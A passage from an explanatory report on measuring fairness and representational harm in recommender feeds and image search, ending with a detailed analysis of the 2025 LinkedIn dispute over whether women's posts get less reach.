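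The county with more Black users has more amplified users, although Black users in both counties are less likely to be amplified than their neighbours. This could happen if that county were a city with more events to tweet about. Belli and colleagues did not control for whether counties were urban or rural, and they acknowledge that all the amplified users in a largely Black county could be of other races.

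The audit also counted only impressions on ranked timelines, without comparing them with a chronological feed, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from differences in what people posted. Its main advantage is privacy, since the researchers never knew or guessed any user's race. But the method works only in countries where people of different races live in different places, and it can't measure differences by gender, because nearly every county has about as many women as men.

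### Measures that need no groups

A company can avoid group data by measuring how unequally exposure is spread across all creators. LinkedIn similarly used the Atkinson index to measure inequality in its members' activity. With this approach, no one has to disclose their group or be assigned to one. However, reducing overall inequality may not reduce the gaps between groups.

Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, using 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 174,600 people whose accounts other researchers had matched to US voter records. For every day of the year they calculated two measures of inequality in the likes and retweets that authors received. One was the share that went to the top 1% of authors. The other was the Gini coefficient, which for N people with amounts I₁ to I_N is

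Gini = Σ |Iₚ − I_q| / (2N × ΣI), with the upper sum taken over all pairs p and q

It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

They compared these with two measures of group gaps: how far the groups' averages typically lay from the mean of those averages, and how the worst-off group compared with the best-off. Days with more inequality tended to have larger typical gaps, with correlations of up to 0.61 for single characteristics such as race or age, and up to 0.78 for combinations of two. The correlation with the worst-off group's position was weaker. Groups defined by political affiliation alone showed no significant correlation.

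Ghosh and colleagues also use a toy example with six people in two groups to show that the two kinds of measure can diverge. The amounts below reproduce the example's results.

| | Group A | Group B | Gini | Typical group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 50 | 0.25 | 13.3 |
| The first and last people swap amounts | 50, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Richer people give to poorer ones in their own group | 20, 20, 20 | 45, 50, 45 | 0.21 | 13.3 |

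The swap removes the gap between the groups without changing the Gini coefficient, while the gifts reduce the coefficient and leave the gap as it was.

Part of the correlation on Twitter may also be arithmetic. When one author's tweet goes viral, both inequality and the average for that author's group rise. An extra million likes raises the average by 100 in a group of 10,000 and by 1,000 in a group of 1,000. This could help explain why the correlations were higher for combined groups, which are smaller. A correlation produced this way would not mean that a company could close a racial gap by reducing inequality. Ghosh and colleagues call for experiments to test whether it could.

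Another limitation is that likes and retweets depend on what viewers do as well as on what Twitter showed them. The measures are still an easy way to notice when attention is becoming more concentrated.

### Combined groups

Separate figures for race and gender can hide gaps between groups defined by both. Suppose an app has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and average exposure is 120 for Black men and white women but 80 for Black women and white men. Black people, white people, men and women all average 100, so neither a race audit nor a gender audit would show a gap. Yet Black women get a third less exposure than Black men or white women.

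Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each. European audits may have several thousand groups, according to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). If 5% of an app's 10,000 creators are Black women and 1% of those women are Deaf, the app has 500 creators who are Black women, and five of them are Deaf.

In a very small group, even the most extreme result may not be statistically significant. Half of all creators get less exposure than the median, so all four members of a four-person group would fall below it by chance one time in 16. That is about 6%, which is above the 5% threshold for significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for groups of different sizes.

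Larger groups can need surprisingly many people too, because exposure varies so much between creators. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / gap)²

If the standard deviation is 300 and the gap is 20, an auditor needs about 3,500 creators per group. If labelling errors shrink the gap to 14, the auditor needs about 7,200. Comparing Black women with a much larger group requires only about 1,800 Black women when the gap is 20, but more data on everyone else will not lower that number further. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives similar calculations for yes-or-no predictions, including for groups of unequal size.

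A large platform has enough creators for many of these comparisons, but it may not have enough labels. If an app with a million creators had 50,000 Black women and 6% of them reported their race and gender, it would have labels for 3,000, of whom perhaps 30 would be Deaf. Guessing the missing labels makes the groups larger but less accurate. If guesses about race and gender are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right for only about 72% of Black women.

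*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the measured gap is 20 and its confidence interval runs from 5 to 35, the score is 5. If the interval runs from −5 to 45, the score is 0. This stops engineers from trying to fix gaps that are only noise, but on a dashboard it would give many small groups a zero whether or not the system treated them fairly. A company that uses such a score should show the interval beside it, or mark the group as unresolved, so that nobody takes a zero caused by too little data as evidence of no harm.

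## Measuring how people are shown as well as how often

Even when an auditor has reliable labels and a sensible baseline, a recommender can pass every exposure test for a group while showing viewers only a narrow version of it. Suppose women write 30% of the posts on an app and receive 30% of the impressions, and their posts appear in the same positions as men's. In one week they publish 1,000 posts, which get a total of 100,000 impressions.

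| Women's posts about | Published | Share of published | Impressions | Share of impressions | Impressions per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 200 | 20% | 60,000 | 60% | 300 |
| Everything else | 800 | 80% | 40,000 | 40% | 50 |

Although women as a group have lost no exposure, posts about clothes, make-up or bodies get six times as many impressions as other posts. As a result, viewers mostly see women discussing how they look, and a woman who explains tax law has a small audience.

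### The shown-to-published ratio

A simple way to express this skew is

ratio = topic's share of the group's impressions / topic's share of the group's published posts

The ratio is 60/20 = 3 for appearance and 40/80 = 0.5 for everything else. A ratio of 1 means the feed shows a topic as often as the group posts about it. The same calculation works for any feature somebody can label, such as a person's role in a video or the tone of a caption.

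Comparing ratios between groups can mislead. Suppose men post about appearance half as often as women, in 10% of their posts, and the feed gives their appearance posts the same sixfold advantage. Appearance then takes up 40% of men's impressions, so their ratio is 4. A manager might conclude that the feed pushes men towards appearance harder than it pushes women, although it treats their posts identically. The ratio also has a ceiling, which is 2 for a topic that makes up half of a group's posts. Impressions per post better reflect how the ranking treats each group, and shares of impressions better reflect what viewers see.

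The ratio takes the published posts as given, so it cannot detect a skew in what the app has already led creators to post. It also treats a make-up artist's tutorial and a humiliating comment on someone's weight as the same kind of post. It covers only posts by women, though much of what viewers see of women comes from other people's accounts.

### What else to record

An auditor can fill some of these gaps by recording the context of each impression, such as the search or topic that led to it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes earlier research on clinical image banks in which darker skin was either absent or shown only in pictures of disease. Counting the pictures of darker skin would not reveal the second pattern.

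Searches that name a group need to be counted separately. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, studied the image searches of several hundred Americans and found that Black participants were about nine percentage points more likely than others to include the word "Black" when searching for pictures of people. Some of them probably had to ask for results that other users got by default. Searches that name a group can also return demeaning results. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, cite Safiya Noble's finding that Google promoted racist and misogynistic material for searches such as "black girls".

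The items next to a post matter too. If 4% of a feed's items are toxic and their positions are random, a post with one neighbour above and one below has a toxic neighbour about 8% of the time. If posts by Muslim creators have a toxic neighbour 20% of the time, the topic, the viewers' habits or the ranking may be placing them near toxic items more often than chance would. An auditor should read the toxic neighbouring posts before deciding that they are aimed at Muslims.

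An average can also hide differences between audiences. In the example above, posts about appearance might make up 90% of the women's posts that men see and 30% of those that women see. If men and women each account for half of the impressions, the overall share is still 60%.

Finally, an auditor should count posts by a group separately from posts about it. Suppose Deaf people write half of an app's posts about deafness but get only 20% of the impressions on that subject, a ratio of 0.4. Most of what users see about deafness then comes from hearing people. Deaf creators' total exposure could still match its baseline if their cooking videos do well.

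### What image searches showed

Researchers have studied these questions most thoroughly in image search, where anyone can enter the same words and count the people in the results. For the best-known early study, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. They paid people to label the gender of anyone pictured, kept the 45 occupations with clear enough results, and compared the pictures with US employment statistics.

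For an occupation in which half the workers were women, the fitted model predicted that about 45% of the images would show women (confidence interval 39% to 48%). There was weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that the images exaggerated existing imbalances, making jobs done mostly by men look even more male.

The pictures also differed in how they portrayed people. Kay and colleagues named one pattern the "sexy construction worker problem" because many of the women in hard hats were shown as sexualized caricatures and almost certainly did not work in construction. People rated pictures as more professional and less inappropriate when the person shown matched the occupation's usual gender. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' own prejudice may explain part of that difference.

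In another experiment, they put together pages of eight results with different proportions of men and women, and asked people how well each page matched the search. People preferred more men for male-dominated jobs and more women for female-dominated ones, even after the researchers controlled for how professional or attractive the pictures looked. A company whose dashboard measured only satisfaction with its search engine would have had a reason to keep the stereotype.

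The pages also changed what people believed, though only slightly. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, saw one of the made-up pages and estimated again. The page accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, so replacing a page of men with a page of women would raise someone's estimate by roughly seven percentage points. The experiment measured the effect immediately, so it does not show whether the change lasted.

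Later studies found a similar pattern. Pew Research Center (2018) examined over 10,000 images for 105 occupations and found that women appeared lower in the results than men. *An Image of Society* (2021) estimated that an occupation with 50% women would have 42% women in its search results, and that people of colour made up 16% of the people shown but 22% of the workforce. According to the Institute for Public Relations, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed participants fake search results for little-known professions, and those who saw a more even balance of men and women chose to hire more women. Their experiment supports the account of representational harm as a change in people's minds, because it measures that change directly.

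Most people seldom search for occupations, even though occupations are an obvious place to look for stereotypes. Gleason and colleagues therefore collected 54,070 real searches and picked out 1,481 that called for pictures of people without specifying who. Fashion accounted for over 30% of these. The researchers ran the searches on Google and Bing in 2022 and had people label a sample of the top 15 results.

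Neither search engine showed significantly more of one gender than the other. But about two thirds of the images showed people in the three lightest of ten skin tones, and over 80% showed people who looked 40 or younger. The skin-tone result is less certain than the others, since the labellers often disagreed and their own skin tones influenced their answers. There is also no census of skin tones to compare it with. To protect the labellers, the researchers removed searches that returned sexual images, which was reasonable but excluded some of the searches most likely to return demeaning results.

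### Age differences and Instagram

A page of results can contain equal numbers of men and women and still misrepresent both. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women consistently appeared younger than men. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 5.35 years younger in Google Images. In a set of YouTube clips, software classified 33% of the women and 20% of the men as young.

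The US workforce has no such gap. In sales, women were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, but Google Images showed the men as older. However, many of the datasets are old, and the celebrity pictures partly reflect whom film studios hire. The study measures what is available online and what searches return, not what YouTube recommends.

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 459 people. Some searched Google for pictures of occupations and uploaded one for each, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. When people uploaded a picture of a woman, their guesses for the age of workers in that occupation were 5.46 years lower than the guesses of people who uploaded a picture of a man. But participants chose their own pictures, so some of that difference may reflect what they already thought. The control group allows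 a more careful comparison. Control participants who believed that an occupation was mostly female also guessed younger ages, by 2.15 years, and seeing the images of occupations widened that gap by 0.84 years.

Feeds are harder to study because each viewer gets a different one. AlgorithmWatch's *Undress or fail* (2020) reports what amounts to a shown-to-published comparison on Instagram. Volunteers followed a set of professional creators and let the researchers record which of the creators' posts appeared in their feeds. Pictures of women in underwear or swimwear, or of bare-chested men, appeared in 21% of the posts the creators published and 30% of those the volunteers saw. The ratio is about 1.4, and posts with such pictures appeared, on average, about 1.6 times as often as the others.

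Posts with pictures of women in underwear or bikinis were 54% more likely to appear, and posts with pictures of bare-chested men were 28% more likely, so women had more to gain from undressing than men did. Posts with pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear.

Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed. In a statement quoted by ITP Live, it said that it ranked posts by the interests people had shown and not by "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". The two positions are compatible, because a system with no rule about swimwear will still promote it if viewers linger on it. A few volunteers saw a mixture close to what the creators had published, which suggests that viewers' habits had some influence. AlgorithmWatch later replicated the result with many more variables, but the evidence is from 2020 and cannot establish how Instagram ranks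 posts now.

### When the recommender writes the words

In all these cases, people made the pictures and software chose among them. Some recommendation systems now also use language models to write captions, suggest searches or summarize results. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), by Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest, describes six ways this can go wrong.

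| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory content | The system adds an insulting or stereotyped idea about a group | A search about tall women leads to a suggestion about "maintaining healthy weight" |
| Erasure or reification | The system assumes the wrong identity | "Bi pride outfit ideas" leads to "gay pride flag shirts" |
| Poor quality of service | The system ignores a characteristic that the user specified | "Outfits for women 50+" leads to general suggestions about stylish footwear |
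| Sanitization | Cheerful wording conceals something harmful | A caption for a photograph of used syringes celebrates clean communities |
| Hallucination | The text makes a claim that nothing in the input supports | A description wrongly calls a product suitable for a vulnerable group |
| Superfluous pro-social wording | The text draws needless attention to a group | A caption praises the "diverse" looks of one group of women but doesn't mention another group's skin tone |

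All of these problems can occur without changing how many impressions anybody gets. Sanitization can also escape a safety check that covers only the caption, because the caption is pleasant, so a reviewer has to compare it with the picture. Attempts to prevent one problem can cause another. GPT-4o produced the useless suggestions for women over 50 after the researchers told it not to mention the user's sensitive characteristics.

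The shown-to-published ratio doesn't work for generated text, because there is no published original for the denominator. Auditors can instead change only the group indicated in the prompt and compare the outputs. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o for travel tips for Ali and for Michael, it advised Ali to "verify" his documents and Michael to "organize" his. A single pair is weak evidence, since a language model may word the same answer differently each time, and it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

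Guilbeault and colleagues used the same approach with enough samples to estimate the size of the difference. They had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, 20 for each combination of name and occupation. Résumés with women's names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than those with men's names. The study used GPT-4o mini in June 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models, but a company could run the same test on whichever model writes its captions.

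### Does the number measure the harm?

Construct validity is the extent to which a number measures the thing it is named after. A count of "demeaning captions" may be repeatable but a poor measure of how often captions demean people.

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched 14,560 automatic captions for demeaning words. Many words have several meanings, only some of them insulting. They counted 7 captions when every meaning of the word had to be demeaning, 28 when its most common meaning had to be, and 613 when any demeaning meaning was enough. One of their examples is "portrait of a crazy clown", which insults nobody if the photograph shows an actual clown.

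They responded by publishing all three figures and using several measures for each type of harm. For instance, they looked for people whom a caption failed to mention. Using several measures is better than relying on one word list, though several poor measures can share the same fault.

The ratio for appearance posts has similar weaknesses. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of appearance posts but also mislabels 10% of other posts as appearance posts. It would put the published share at 26% and the shown share at 58%, for a ratio of 2.2 instead of 3. That error is easy to correct after checking a sample by hand. Deciding whether a post about skin cancer or a bodybuilding contest belongs in the category is harder, because the answer depends on why the auditor was worried about appearance.

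Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, recommend separating these decisions. They recommend that an auditor write down a definition of the harm, build a measure, apply it, and then test whether the results fit the definition. They say researchers often skip the definition, which makes it impossible to assess how well a measure works. For the appearance example, the definition might be "showing women as valuable mainly for their looks". The auditor could then ask people, including women from the group, to read a sample of posts and judge whether the high-scoring feeds do this more than the low-scoring ones.

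### Why companies rarely use existing measures

Between June and August 2024, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people, mostly at technology companies, who evaluated language-model systems for representational harm. No more than two of them used the same published test, dataset or tool. All 12 had rejected published measures that did not fit their product. One had examined a dataset meant to test for gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) appears to report the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

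Interviewees also struggled to act on the results. One asked about a score, "when will this number become problematic?" Some gave low priority to harms they had no plan to fix, and some said their companies offered little incentive to measure representational harm. Another interviewee's company wanted a short list of test cases that must never fail, which is hard to extract from a large benchmark.

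Most of this should apply to feeds. A list of American racial stereotypes will be of little use to a video app in Indonesia. A manager who sees a ratio of 3 will want to know whether it is high enough to worry about. Harvey and colleagues suggest publishing the scores a measure gives known datasets, and a company could report the ratio for many topics and groups so that managers can see whether 3 is unusual. The engineers interviewed in the earlier study of recommendation teams also described limited time and weak incentives for fairness work.

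Half of the interviewees distrusted public benchmarks because a language model might have seen the answers in training. An audit of a feed's own logs doesn't have that problem, although an audit of its automatic captions might. The interviews can't show how common any of these difficulties are. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 strangers and interviewed only one, and the people who took part may have been unusually frustrated.

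### What creators can tell an auditor

Creators often notice a pattern before anyone has measured it. Suppose a dozen Black creators on a video app say that their views fall whenever they post about racism. From these reports, an auditor can learn which topics to check, what the creators believe is happening and how they have responded. Any removal notices the app sent them are direct evidence that it removed those posts.

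The interviews can't establish that the app treats Black creators differently. Views vary a great deal from post to post, people remember the posts that did badly, and white creators who post about racism may lose just as many views. The interviews also can't show how common the experience is, because they cover only a dozen people, all volunteers. To test the claim, the company would have to compare impressions per post by topic and race, and check whether viewers responded differently to the posts.

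Creators are the best source on why they post what they do, and an auditor needs that information to interpret the ratio, even though anonymous statements are weak evidence about an algorithm. The technology site Nextpit was therefore too harsh in dismissing the influencers quoted in a Mediapart investigation of Instagram on the grounds that they were anonymous and their statements proved nothing.

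Suppose the women in the first example notice that their appearance posts get six times the impressions of their other posts, and raise them from 20% to 40% of what they publish. If the feed keeps the same sixfold advantage, appearance posts will take up 80% of their impressions. The ratio of impression share to posting share will fall from 3 to 2, which looks like an improvement, but viewers will see less of anything else the women do. Logs would record the change in what the women post, but somebody would have to ask them whether they had wanted to make it.

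## The LinkedIn gender dispute and what each side could measure

In late 2025 many women on LinkedIn suspected that the site showed their posts to fewer people than it showed men's. Some changed their profiles to male to see whether their figures would improve, and reported very large gains. LinkedIn replied that its ranking does not use gender and that its own tests had found no effect. The two sides were arguing about different things, because "gender bias" covered at least four different claims, and neither side published the data needed to settle any of them.

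### The profile experiments

The dispute began in the summer of 2025, when the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to post the same content as they did, at the same time. The women had a combined following of over 154,000, and the men about 9,400 (Rosseinsky, *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*). Gallop's post reached about 800 people, while each man's post got several thousand impressions (Telford, *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*).

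That autumn, women began changing their profiles. One saw 238% more impressions within a day. The table shows other results, collected by Rosseinsky and in Hinchliffe's *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (2025), Sifted's *What women 'bro-coding' their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe's tech industry* (2025) and TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*.

| Person | What changed | Reported result | Source |
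|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile wording and the style of her posts | Views up 399% in a week | Rosseinsky |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, to "Luke" | Impressions up 818% in 24 hours | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting, but not name, pronouns or photograph | Impressions up 914% in two weeks | Sifted |
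| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled over some three months | Rosseinsky |
| Frank Dias | Gender, from male to female | Engagement fell | TechFinitive |

Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments about the experiments and found that some participants, both women and men, saw little change in their visibility.

Cass Cooper, a Black writer and inclusion strategist, saw her reach fall after she switched to male on LinkedIn. She attributed the drop to race, because the platform would now classify her as a Black man, not a white one. Hinchliffe and Rosseinsky describe a single switch, but Telford says that Cooper presented herself first as a white man, which cut her reach drastically, and then as a Black man, which cut it further. If Telford is right, race can't explain the whole result, since her reach also fell when she presented as a white man. One person's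 figures over a few days are weak evidence either way, but the evidence for most of the reported gains is no stronger.

### Why the gains are hard to interpret

Several women changed more than their listed gender. Cornish had ChatGPT rewrite her profile in what she called a more "male coded" style, replacing words such as "communicator" with talk of "driving ethical growth". She also had it rewrite old posts that had done badly. Her gains could have come from the gender change, the rewritten profile, the new writing style or chance, since posts chosen because they did unusually badly tend to do better the second time.

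Timing and subject matter also made the results hard to interpret. Rachel Fairley's reach rose sharply within two hours of her switch, but she had switched on International Men's Day and was posting about it while users across the site were discussing the topic. LinkedIn was also changing its ranking. Its vice president of engineering wrote in August 2025 that the company had recently introduced large language models into the feed, so differences between months could reflect the new software.

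Nobody assigned the changes at random, and people with striking results had more reason to publish them. To see how much this could matter, suppose a woman's weekly impressions vary by chance, exceeding 2.2 times her usual number in about one week in six and falling below 45% of it in another one in six. Now suppose 1,000 such women switch to male, and switching has no effect. If the logarithm of weekly impressions follows a normal distribution, about 150 of them will still see a rise of 220% or more the next week, and about 25 will see a rise of 818% or more. Just as many will see their impressions fall by the same factors, but posts about those falls are less likely to go viral.

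The comparison of identical posts avoids the problem of rewriting, but it involved only four people. Gallop had used LinkedIn for 20 years, so her audience may include many people who no longer visit. Identical posts can also perform very differently for reasons unrelated to gender. In a third of cases in the Bluesky audit described earlier, one copy of a text was in a feed's top 50 while another was missing.

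The most informative reports come from women who changed only the gender setting. As Social Media Today pointed out, some of them kept their names and photographs, so viewers' prejudice was an unlikely cause of their gains. More likely causes are LinkedIn's software, chance or something else that changed at the same time.

### LinkedIn's reply

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, answered in a company blog post. RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*, a software vendor's comparison of popular beliefs with LinkedIn's own documents, dates it to 20 November 2025. Jain made three claims:

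- Age, race, gender and other demographic details are not among the signals that LinkedIn's algorithms use to decide how visible a post is in the feed.
- LinkedIn's teams tested a number of the posts that members had compared. The posts got different levels of engagement, but their distribution "was not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information".
- LinkedIn runs internal tests to check that no group's posts are "systematically ranked lower relative to another". It also checks whether one group gets a worse feed, for instance whether women see more irrelevant items than men.

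A spokesperson later told Rosseinsky that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how content appears, and that LinkedIn regularly checks for gender-related disparities across millions of posts.

The claim about signals is specific, LinkedIn's engineers can check whether it is true, and a false statement would be a serious risk for the company. The claim about testing is harder to assess because "a number of these posts" could mean five or 5,000, and a test of five posts could miss a large effect. A reader would need the sample size, the estimated effect and its margin of error.

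Social Media Today thought it odd for LinkedIn to mention tests by gender, because running them shows that the company has the data and could use it to change people's reach. But having the data does not mean that the ranking model receives it. A company needs data on people's gender to test a model's results by gender, even if the model doesn't use that data.

### The fairness framework

Jain's checks reflect a framework that she and others at LinkedIn had published two years before. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues sum it up in an equation:

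AI fairness = equal AI treatment + product equity

The framework illustrates the difference between equal treatment and product equity with a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the qualified people, a model that treats everyone equally will produce that list. Showing the recruiter more women is a matter of product equity. LinkedIn might, for instance, tell recruiters that women are under-represented in their results and suggest a broader search. The framework separates the two so that engineers don't have to decide, model by model, how much inequality to correct. LinkedIn's earlier inequality tests measured outcomes instead. Guillaume Saint-Jacques, who worked on them, told Fortune (2020) that treating people the same way may not make their outcomes equal.

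For creators in the feed, equal treatment means passing the predictive parity test described earlier, which requires equal outcomes at equal scores. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, write the condition as

E(Y | G = g₁, S = s) = E(Y | G = g₂, S = s), for every score s

Here S is the model's score, G is the creator's group, and Y is the outcome, such as whether a viewer reacted. The paper also adapts the test to data in which the same person appears many times, as people do on a social network, because ordinary tests assume independent observations.

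LinkedIn's own case study shows that leaving gender out of a model does not guarantee a pass. It concerned "People Also Viewed", the profile suggestions that underrated women. The team tried to close the gap both with and without information about gender:

| Version of the model | Remaining gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% |
| With a large set of extra features, but not gender | 13.1% |
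| With extra features chosen to reduce the gap, but not gender | 10.7% |
| With gender as a feature | 2.8% |
| With scores adjusted separately for men and women | 0% |

These figures come from offline tests. When LinkedIn tested the separate adjustment on live users, the gap shrank and clicks and other actions on profiles rose by 2%. The only methods that nearly closed the gap used gender directly. Jain's statement that the feed ignores gender may well be true, but by LinkedIn's own standard it is not evidence that the feed treats men and women equally. Results from the parity test would be evidence of that, but LinkedIn has not published them for the feed.

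### What the test catches and what it passes

| Situation | Result for women's posts |
|---|---|
| The model predicts a 5% response to certain posts by men and by women, but viewers respond to 5% of the men's and 7% of the women's | Fail |
| The model favours an assertive style that more men use, although viewers like other styles just as much | Fail |
| The model favours an assertive style, and viewers do respond to it more | Pass |
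| Some viewers ignore women's posts out of prejudice, and the model predicts this accurately | Pass |
| An earlier stage discards women's posts, so nobody sees them | Pass, because these posts have no recorded response |

The test is therefore relevant to the complaint about "bro-coded" language, but it can detect a penalty only if viewers' behaviour does not justify it. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If a group has rarely engaged with the site, the model will predict little response to its members, and a highly qualified member may never appear. They suggest setting aside a share of visits, such as 5%, for showing people about whom the model has too little data.

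Passing is very weak evidence of how large the gap in exposure is. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) proves that a model can pass while giving two groups almost completely different results. DiCiccio and colleagues describe a lender whose model scores every man's risk of default below one half and every woman's above it. No man and woman share a score, so there is nothing to compare and the model passes, whatever the true default rates. DiCiccio and colleagues propose a stricter version, which also requires that people with a higher score in one group have a higher rate of the outcome than people with a lower score in the other.

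Feeds are also harder to test because they rank posts by a weighted total of several predictions. DiCiccio and colleagues note that each prediction can pass while the total fails, so a company has to test both. Even then, the test doesn't evaluate the choice of weights. If women's posts attracted more comments and men's attracted more clicks, raising the weight on clicks would move men's posts up the feed without making any prediction less accurate.

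*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) describes a method for auditors who can't see an algorithm's scores, which compares neighbours in a ranked list. If women consistently do better than the men directly above them, after a correction for position, swapping them would improve the list, so the ranking is biased against women. The researchers applied the method to LinkedIn's job notifications and found the reverse, with men doing better than the women ranked just above them. They could also check the algorithm's scores, which confirmed the result.

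This method can miss bias. Suppose each list contains one man and one woman, and the woman's click rate minus the man's is equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5 percentage points. A biased site puts the woman first only if she leads by more than one point. In a tenth of the lists, it wrongly places her second. But the men in first place still have click rates two points higher, on average, than the women below them, so the site passes the test. Roth and colleagues note that the problem shrinks in long lists, where neighbours are closer in quality.

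### Four different questions

LinkedIn's most direct answer in the dispute was that the gender setting does not affect reach. The best evidence against this comes from women who reported a jump in reach after changing only that setting. Their reports justify a proper test but don't outweigh the company's statement, because such jumps could often happen by chance and many people saw no change.

LinkedIn's denial leaves open whether gendered language affects reach, because writing style is not demographic information, though a ranking system can use it as a proxy for gender. The language models that Pagan and colleagues tested could favour men on the basis of text alone, so an effect is plausible. LinkedIn has also said that its feed uses an author's experience, skills and profile, so Cornish's new profile could have changed her ranking even if her gender setting had no effect.

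Women could get less reach than men on average even if LinkedIn's gender setting has no effect. Suppose assertive posts get 1,200 impressions and other posts get 800, regardless of author. If men write 60% of their posts in the assertive style and women write 30%, men average 1,040 impressions per post and women 920. A woman averaging 920 who switched entirely to the assertive style would gain about 30%, and if she changed her gender setting the same day, she might credit the setting. In this example, LinkedIn could truthfully say that gender played no part in the ranking, even though women were getting less reach. The company says it checks for such disparities, but it has not published the figures. The women's experiments can't supply them, because they measure changes in individual reach, not averages across all members.

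Jain asked whether women see a worse feed, which is a question about women as viewers. LinkedIn's framework requires the feed to meet a minimum standard of quality for every group. Meeting that standard would be good for women who read LinkedIn, but it wouldn't show whether anyone sees what they post. The profile experiments produced no evidence on whether women see a worse feed.

### An experiment that would answer them

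The gender setting is the easiest to test. Researchers would recruit women who post every week and have them write their posts in advance, so that knowing the setting could not affect what they wrote. A coin toss would decide whether each woman spent her first week with the setting at "male" or "female". After a week's break, she would switch to the other option. Nobody would post about the experiment, and the researchers would commit beforehand to publishing every result.

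With the variation in weekly impressions assumed above, a study would need about 300 women for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% effect at the usual 5% threshold. An effect as large as Taylor's 220%, which would roughly triple reach, would need only about ten volunteers over three weeks. Testing Cooper's explanation would take more people, because researchers would have to compare the effect among Black women and white women. Detecting a 20% difference between the two would require about 600 in each group.

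The same volunteers could test the effect of writing style. Each would write two versions of every post, one in her own style and one in the assertive style, and a coin toss would decide which to publish. Independent readers would check that both versions contained the same information. Each volunteer's profile text would stay the same, or the researchers would vary it in a separate trial.

A difference between the two styles could come from the ranking model or from the readers who respond to the posts. LinkedIn could tell which by having its model score both versions for the same viewers before anyone saw either. It could test the gender setting the same way on millions of past requests, without asking anyone to misstate their gender. Outsiders would have to trust the company's account unless an independent auditor watched the test.

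To measure the overall gap, LinkedIn would need to report impressions per post for women and men, along with their follower counts and how much of their reach came from strangers. It would also need a baseline. RecurPost notes that members can still sort their feeds by "Recent", which shows posts from people they follow in reverse chronological order. Outsiders can compare the ranked feed with this one, but only for posts from followed accounts.

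To compare the quality of the feeds, LinkedIn could ask random samples of women and men to rate posts from near the top of their own feeds, as Agan and colleagues did on Facebook. Clicks alone would be a poor substitute because people can click on posts they would rather not have seen.

### The outside evaluation of Talent Search

The closest independent evidence on an overall gap concerns another LinkedIn product, the search tool recruiters use to find candidates. Behzad and colleagues ran 78 different searches between December 2024 and May 2025, repeated many of them over five days, and collected rankings of about 26,000 people. They inferred gender mainly from first names. Two of the researchers checked 5,700 profiles by hand and agreed with 95% of the gender labels.

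LinkedIn had published a standard to compare the results with. In 2019 it said that it reordered each list so that the share of women near the top matched their share of all the candidates found. If women made up 40% of the candidates, the top 25 should include ten. The measure for each gender is

skew at k = log(share of the top k ÷ share of all candidates)

A value of 0 means an exact match. LinkedIn takes the lower of the two genders' values, and reported that reordering raised the average of that lower value for the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the under-represented gender went from 77% of its expected share to 99%.

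Behzad and colleagues found larger shortfalls, with women under-represented in the top 25 results of nearly every search for a specific job. The gap mostly disappeared by about the hundredth result, which suggests that LinkedIn adjusts these lists by gender but does so poorly at the top. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the average skew was significantly worse than −0.011 at all four cut-offs tested, from 25 to 100.

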